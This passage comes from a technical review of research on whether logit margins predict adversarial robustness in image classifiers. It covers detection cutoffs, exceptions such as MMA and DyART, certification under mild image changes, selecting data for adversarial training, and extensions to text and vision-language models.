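| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.75 | 95.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, highest correlation | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DyART | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-100, lowest correlation | 0.74 | 94.4% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, joint highest correlation | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% |

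Suppose half of 10,000 images are fragile. With the TRADES network, the detector would catch 4,750 of them and wrongly flag about 1,250 robust images. With the MMA network, it would wrongly flag about 4,130, so it would rule out few robust images. DyART has a much higher AUROC than MMA but just as many false alarms. This suggests that a minority of its fragile images have large logit margins, which forces the cutoff up.

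A high correlation doesn't require high robust accuracy. One CIFAR-100 network had a correlation of 0.83 with a robust accuracy of only 19%, compared with 64% for DyART on CIFAR-10. The pattern also extends beyond these two datasets and the ℓ∞ norm. Correlations were 0.63 to 0.78 for five ImageNet networks, measured on 1,000 images, and 0.66 to 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

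The cutoff has to be set separately for each network because logit scales differ. On CIFAR-10, the cutoff that caught 95% of fragile images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across networks, so a margin of 5 would count as safe in one network and fragile in another.

To find a suitable cutoff, Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images and chose the cutoff that best reproduced the robust accuracy of that sample. They then counted the correctly classified images above the cutoff in the whole test set. For the networks with high correlations, the resulting estimate was close to the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench. For most of them, the average error stayed below two percentage points even with only 300 attacked images. The estimates for MMA and DyART were poor.

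### The two exceptions

Surprisingly, logit margin correlates least with distance in networks trained with MMA and DyART, even though both methods estimate each image's distance during training and are designed to increase it. Ngnawé and colleagues don't establish why.

One possible cause of the weak correlation is unequal spacing between the weight vectors in a network's last layer. This layer is a linear classifier acting on features, the values that the earlier layers compute. Its logit margin is proportional to the distance in feature space only if the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart. Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature distance raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART, so unequal spacing explains little of the weakness.

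The training objectives may explain this. Ordinary adversarial training lowers its loss by raising the logit margin at the edge of a fixed perturbation budget, which tends to give distant images large margins. MMA trains on points where two classes tie, and DyART penalizes small distances whatever the logit margin. Both also include an ordinary loss that raises the margins of unchanged images, including those near the boundary. However, MMA's objective can't be the whole explanation, because an MMA network trained for ℓ2 perturbations had a correlation of 0.66, which was the lowest of the ten ℓ2 networks but far above 0.28.

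Another possibility is that the measured distances are wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues used the untargeted version of FAB, and untargeted attacks can miss the nearest boundary. For the same ℓ∞ MMA network, the targeted version of APGD had found many adversarial examples that the untargeted version missed. If FAB has the same weakness, it overestimated many of this network's distances. The ℓ2 MMA network also fits this explanation, since AutoAttack barely lowered its reported robust accuracy. Still, the errors would have to be large to reduce a correlation from about 0.7 to 0.28, and it is unclear whether DyART has the same problem. Remeasuring the distances with targeted attacks would test this explanation.

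Ngnawé and colleagues also looked for a better score for these two networks. They trained a small network, with five layers of 512 units, to take an image's features and predict its measured distance to the decision boundary. They used 5,000 training images, 1,000 of them for validation.

| | Correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| MMA, learned score | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
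| DyART, logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| DyART, learned score | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The features therefore contain information about the measured distance that the logit margin lacks. However, the learned score is less accurate than the logit margin of a typical robust network, and training it requires attacks on thousands of images. If FAB's errors follow a pattern, the score may also reproduce them.

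### Why the two rankings might agree

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't make a network margin-consistent, because it gives each image a minimum distance to the decision boundary but doesn't ensure that images with larger logit margins are farther away. Suppose the gap between the top two logits can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and two images lie 5 and 10 units from the boundary. Their logit margins can't exceed 5 and 10, but they could be 4 and 1, which reverses the order. A large constant doesn't rule out margin consistency either, since multiplying all the logits by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times as large without changing how the images rank by margin or by distance.

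The first-order estimate of an image's distance to the decision boundary is its logit margin divided by the margin's slope. If the margin falls at the same rate from every image to the boundary, distance is proportional to logit margin and the correlation is 1. If the rates differ, an image with a larger margin can be closer to the boundary. For example, an image with a margin of 2 that falls by 0.2 per 1/255 of distance is 10/255 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 4 that falls by 0.5 is only 8/255 away. The rankings can still mostly agree if slopes vary much less than margins do.

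Ngnawé and colleagues offer a related hypothesis that in margin-consistent networks, the layers before the last one locally preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. The closest boundary point in input space would then correspond to the closest one in feature space, and the two distances would be proportional. In support, they found that the distance between an image and its adversarial example in feature space correlated with both the input distance and the logit margin. The hypothesis also requires the constant factor to be similar for different images. The correlations suggest that it is, but they don't explain why adversarial training would have this effect.

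### Standard networks

A large logit margin is a much weaker sign of robustness in networks with standard training than in adversarially trained ones. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained each way on CIFAR-10, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack. In the adversarially trained networks, which had 41.5% robust accuracy, images with large logit margins were much more likely to survive the attacks than those with small margins. The standard networks had larger margins, but even their most confident predictions failed, leaving them with 0% robust accuracy.

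This doesn't prove that the two rankings disagree in standard networks. If every image is within the budget of the decision boundary, a test at that budget can't show which images are closer to it. Ngnawé and colleagues studied only robust networks, reasoning that distances may not be meaningful when all of them are tiny.

A standard network's confidence is also a poor guide to an adversarially trained network's confidence. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by each network's confidence, then counted the images whose positions in two networks' rankings differed by more than half the length of the ranking. On average, 11.8% of images differed this much between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were more confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

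*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) studies random noise instead of attacks. In a two-class linear classifier, the probability that Gaussian noise leaves a prediction unchanged depends on the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, as in randomized smoothing, while softmax confidence depends only on the logit margin. For example, if two images both have a margin of 10, but one has a slope of 5 and the other a slope of 50, the softmax probability is 99.995% for both. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never changes the first prediction but changes the second 16% of the time.

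One study found that softmax probability was not strongly correlated with robustness to noise in standard ResNet-18 networks. The correlation grew when training penalized large gradients, but remained mild. This fits the idea that logit margins become more informative when training controls the gradients. The evidence is indirect because an attacker looks for the worst direction, and noise rarely points that way.

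For mild changes such as small rotations, blur or JPEG compression, a logit margin can give a statistical guarantee even without a known slope. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, start from the fact that a change can flip a prediction only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the logits. Their method, which they tested on several kinds of image classifier, has three steps:

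1. Apply six mild changes to a set of unlabelled images, and record √2 times the largest logit change for each image.
2. Sort these numbers and choose a cutoff near the top. With 999 images and a permitted risk of 5%, it is the 950th smallest.
3. Certify any new image whose logit margin is above the cutoff.

If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the probability that it is certified and still flips is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 runs. Because the 5% applies to all images, including those not certified, up to a quarter of the certified images could flip if the method certified only a fifth of the total. The bound also covers only the changes used to set the cutoff, not the worst perturbation of the same size.

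### Inputs made to fool the score

All the correlations in the study by Ngnawé and colleagues come from unaltered test images. An attacker could submit an image that is already adversarial and has a large logit margin for the wrong class. The adversarial examples that FAB produced in the study had tiny margins. In the network with ordinary adversarial training, 99% were below about 0.06, while the detection cutoff was 11.0, so the detector would flag them. But FAB looks for the shortest perturbation and stops just past the boundary. An attacker whose perturbation budget allows a larger change could go further, and Ngnawé and colleagues left such inputs for future research.

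Kalita and Singh used softmax confidence to distinguish clean images from images attacked by PGD with a budget of 2/255. The AUROC was 0.37, which is worse than guessing and means that attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than clean ones. A score based on whether predictions stay the same when the image is changed slightly reached 0.83. Attackers who took this second score into account could evade it, but their attacks succeeded much less often. Softmax confidence may work better on robust networks, because they limit how far an attacker can raise the margin within a small budget, but we can't tell how much better from correlations on clean images.

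### Choosing which images to attack during training

Adversarial training is slow because it attacks every training image. If small logit margins identify images near the boundary, one could attack only those. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) chose a quarter of each batch at random, with weights inversely proportional to the absolute logit margin. An image with a margin of 0.5 had ten times the weight of one with a margin of 5. They computed an adversarial loss on the selected images and an ordinary loss on the whole batch.

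Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* and added their own score, which measures how much the logits change when an image is flipped, shifted or partly erased, divided by the size of the change in the image. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD at 8/255.

| Images attacked in each batch | Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Asante and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet |
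|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.02 | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |
| Random subset | 30.23 | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| Subset chosen by logit margin | 40.25 | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| Subset chosen by local stability | – | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

Ye and colleagues selected 25% of each batch and found that, on CIFAR-10, choosing by logit margin beat random choice by ten points. Asante and colleagues selected 20% and found no difference on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, choosing by logit margin was worse than random choice.

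Both studies have weaknesses. The attack used by Ye and colleagues may have been too weak, because a network with standard training kept 11.55% accuracy under it, where Seguin and colleagues measured 0%. Asante and colleagues may have used a different version of margin selection from the original. They report that training with it took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 minutes for attacking every image, yet computing a logit margin takes almost no time beyond a forward pass. The two studies also used different networks and combined the losses differently.

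Asante and colleagues argue that a logit margin describes only a single point. They prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at an input and an arbitrarily steep slope next to it. Their proof uses a linear score whose height and slope can be chosen separately, so it doesn't show that this happens in trained networks. Their own score resembles a slope, although flipping an image changes the image far more than any attack within the usual budget. The first-order estimate of distance needs both the margin and the slope, but neither study tested the ratio of margin to slope as a way to choose images.

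Margin consistency may also be absent early in training, when selection matters most. Ngnawé and colleagues measured it in fully trained networks, but a selection rule has to work from the first epochs, before adversarial training has had much effect on the slopes. Ye and colleagues partly allow for this by selecting at random for the first two epochs.

### Text and vision-language models

Text has no equivalent of a small change to every pixel, so distance needs another definition. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who paraphrases a sentence to fool a text classifier. A separate reference model represents the meaning of each sentence as a vector, and there is a limit on how far the paraphrase may move that vector. They divide the classifier's margin by its local sensitivity, which is the most its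 score can change per unit the vector moves. In their linear approximation, a paraphrase can flip the prediction only if this adjusted margin is within the limit.

Suppose one sentence has a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 10, and another has a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 2. Dividing margin by sensitivity gives adjusted margins of 0.2 and 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip the prediction only for the first sentence, even though its margin is twice as large. As with images, the unadjusted margin ranks inputs correctly only if sensitivity doesn't vary too much between them.

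*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses small margins as a training signal for the language models Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On multiple-choice questions, the margin is the correct option's score minus the highest other score. The method treats an answer as fragile if it is wrong or its margin is below a cutoff, which the researchers set from the margins of perturbed validation examples. It penalizes the probability that the model gives to wrong options in fragile answers, especially when the same wrong options keep recurring. In most settings, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing class under perturbations such as typos, distracting text or PGD attacks on images. However, the method also penalizes changes in the model's output under perturbation, which could improve robustness without any ranking by margin, so the improvement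 doesn't establish that small margins identified the inputs closest to the boundary.
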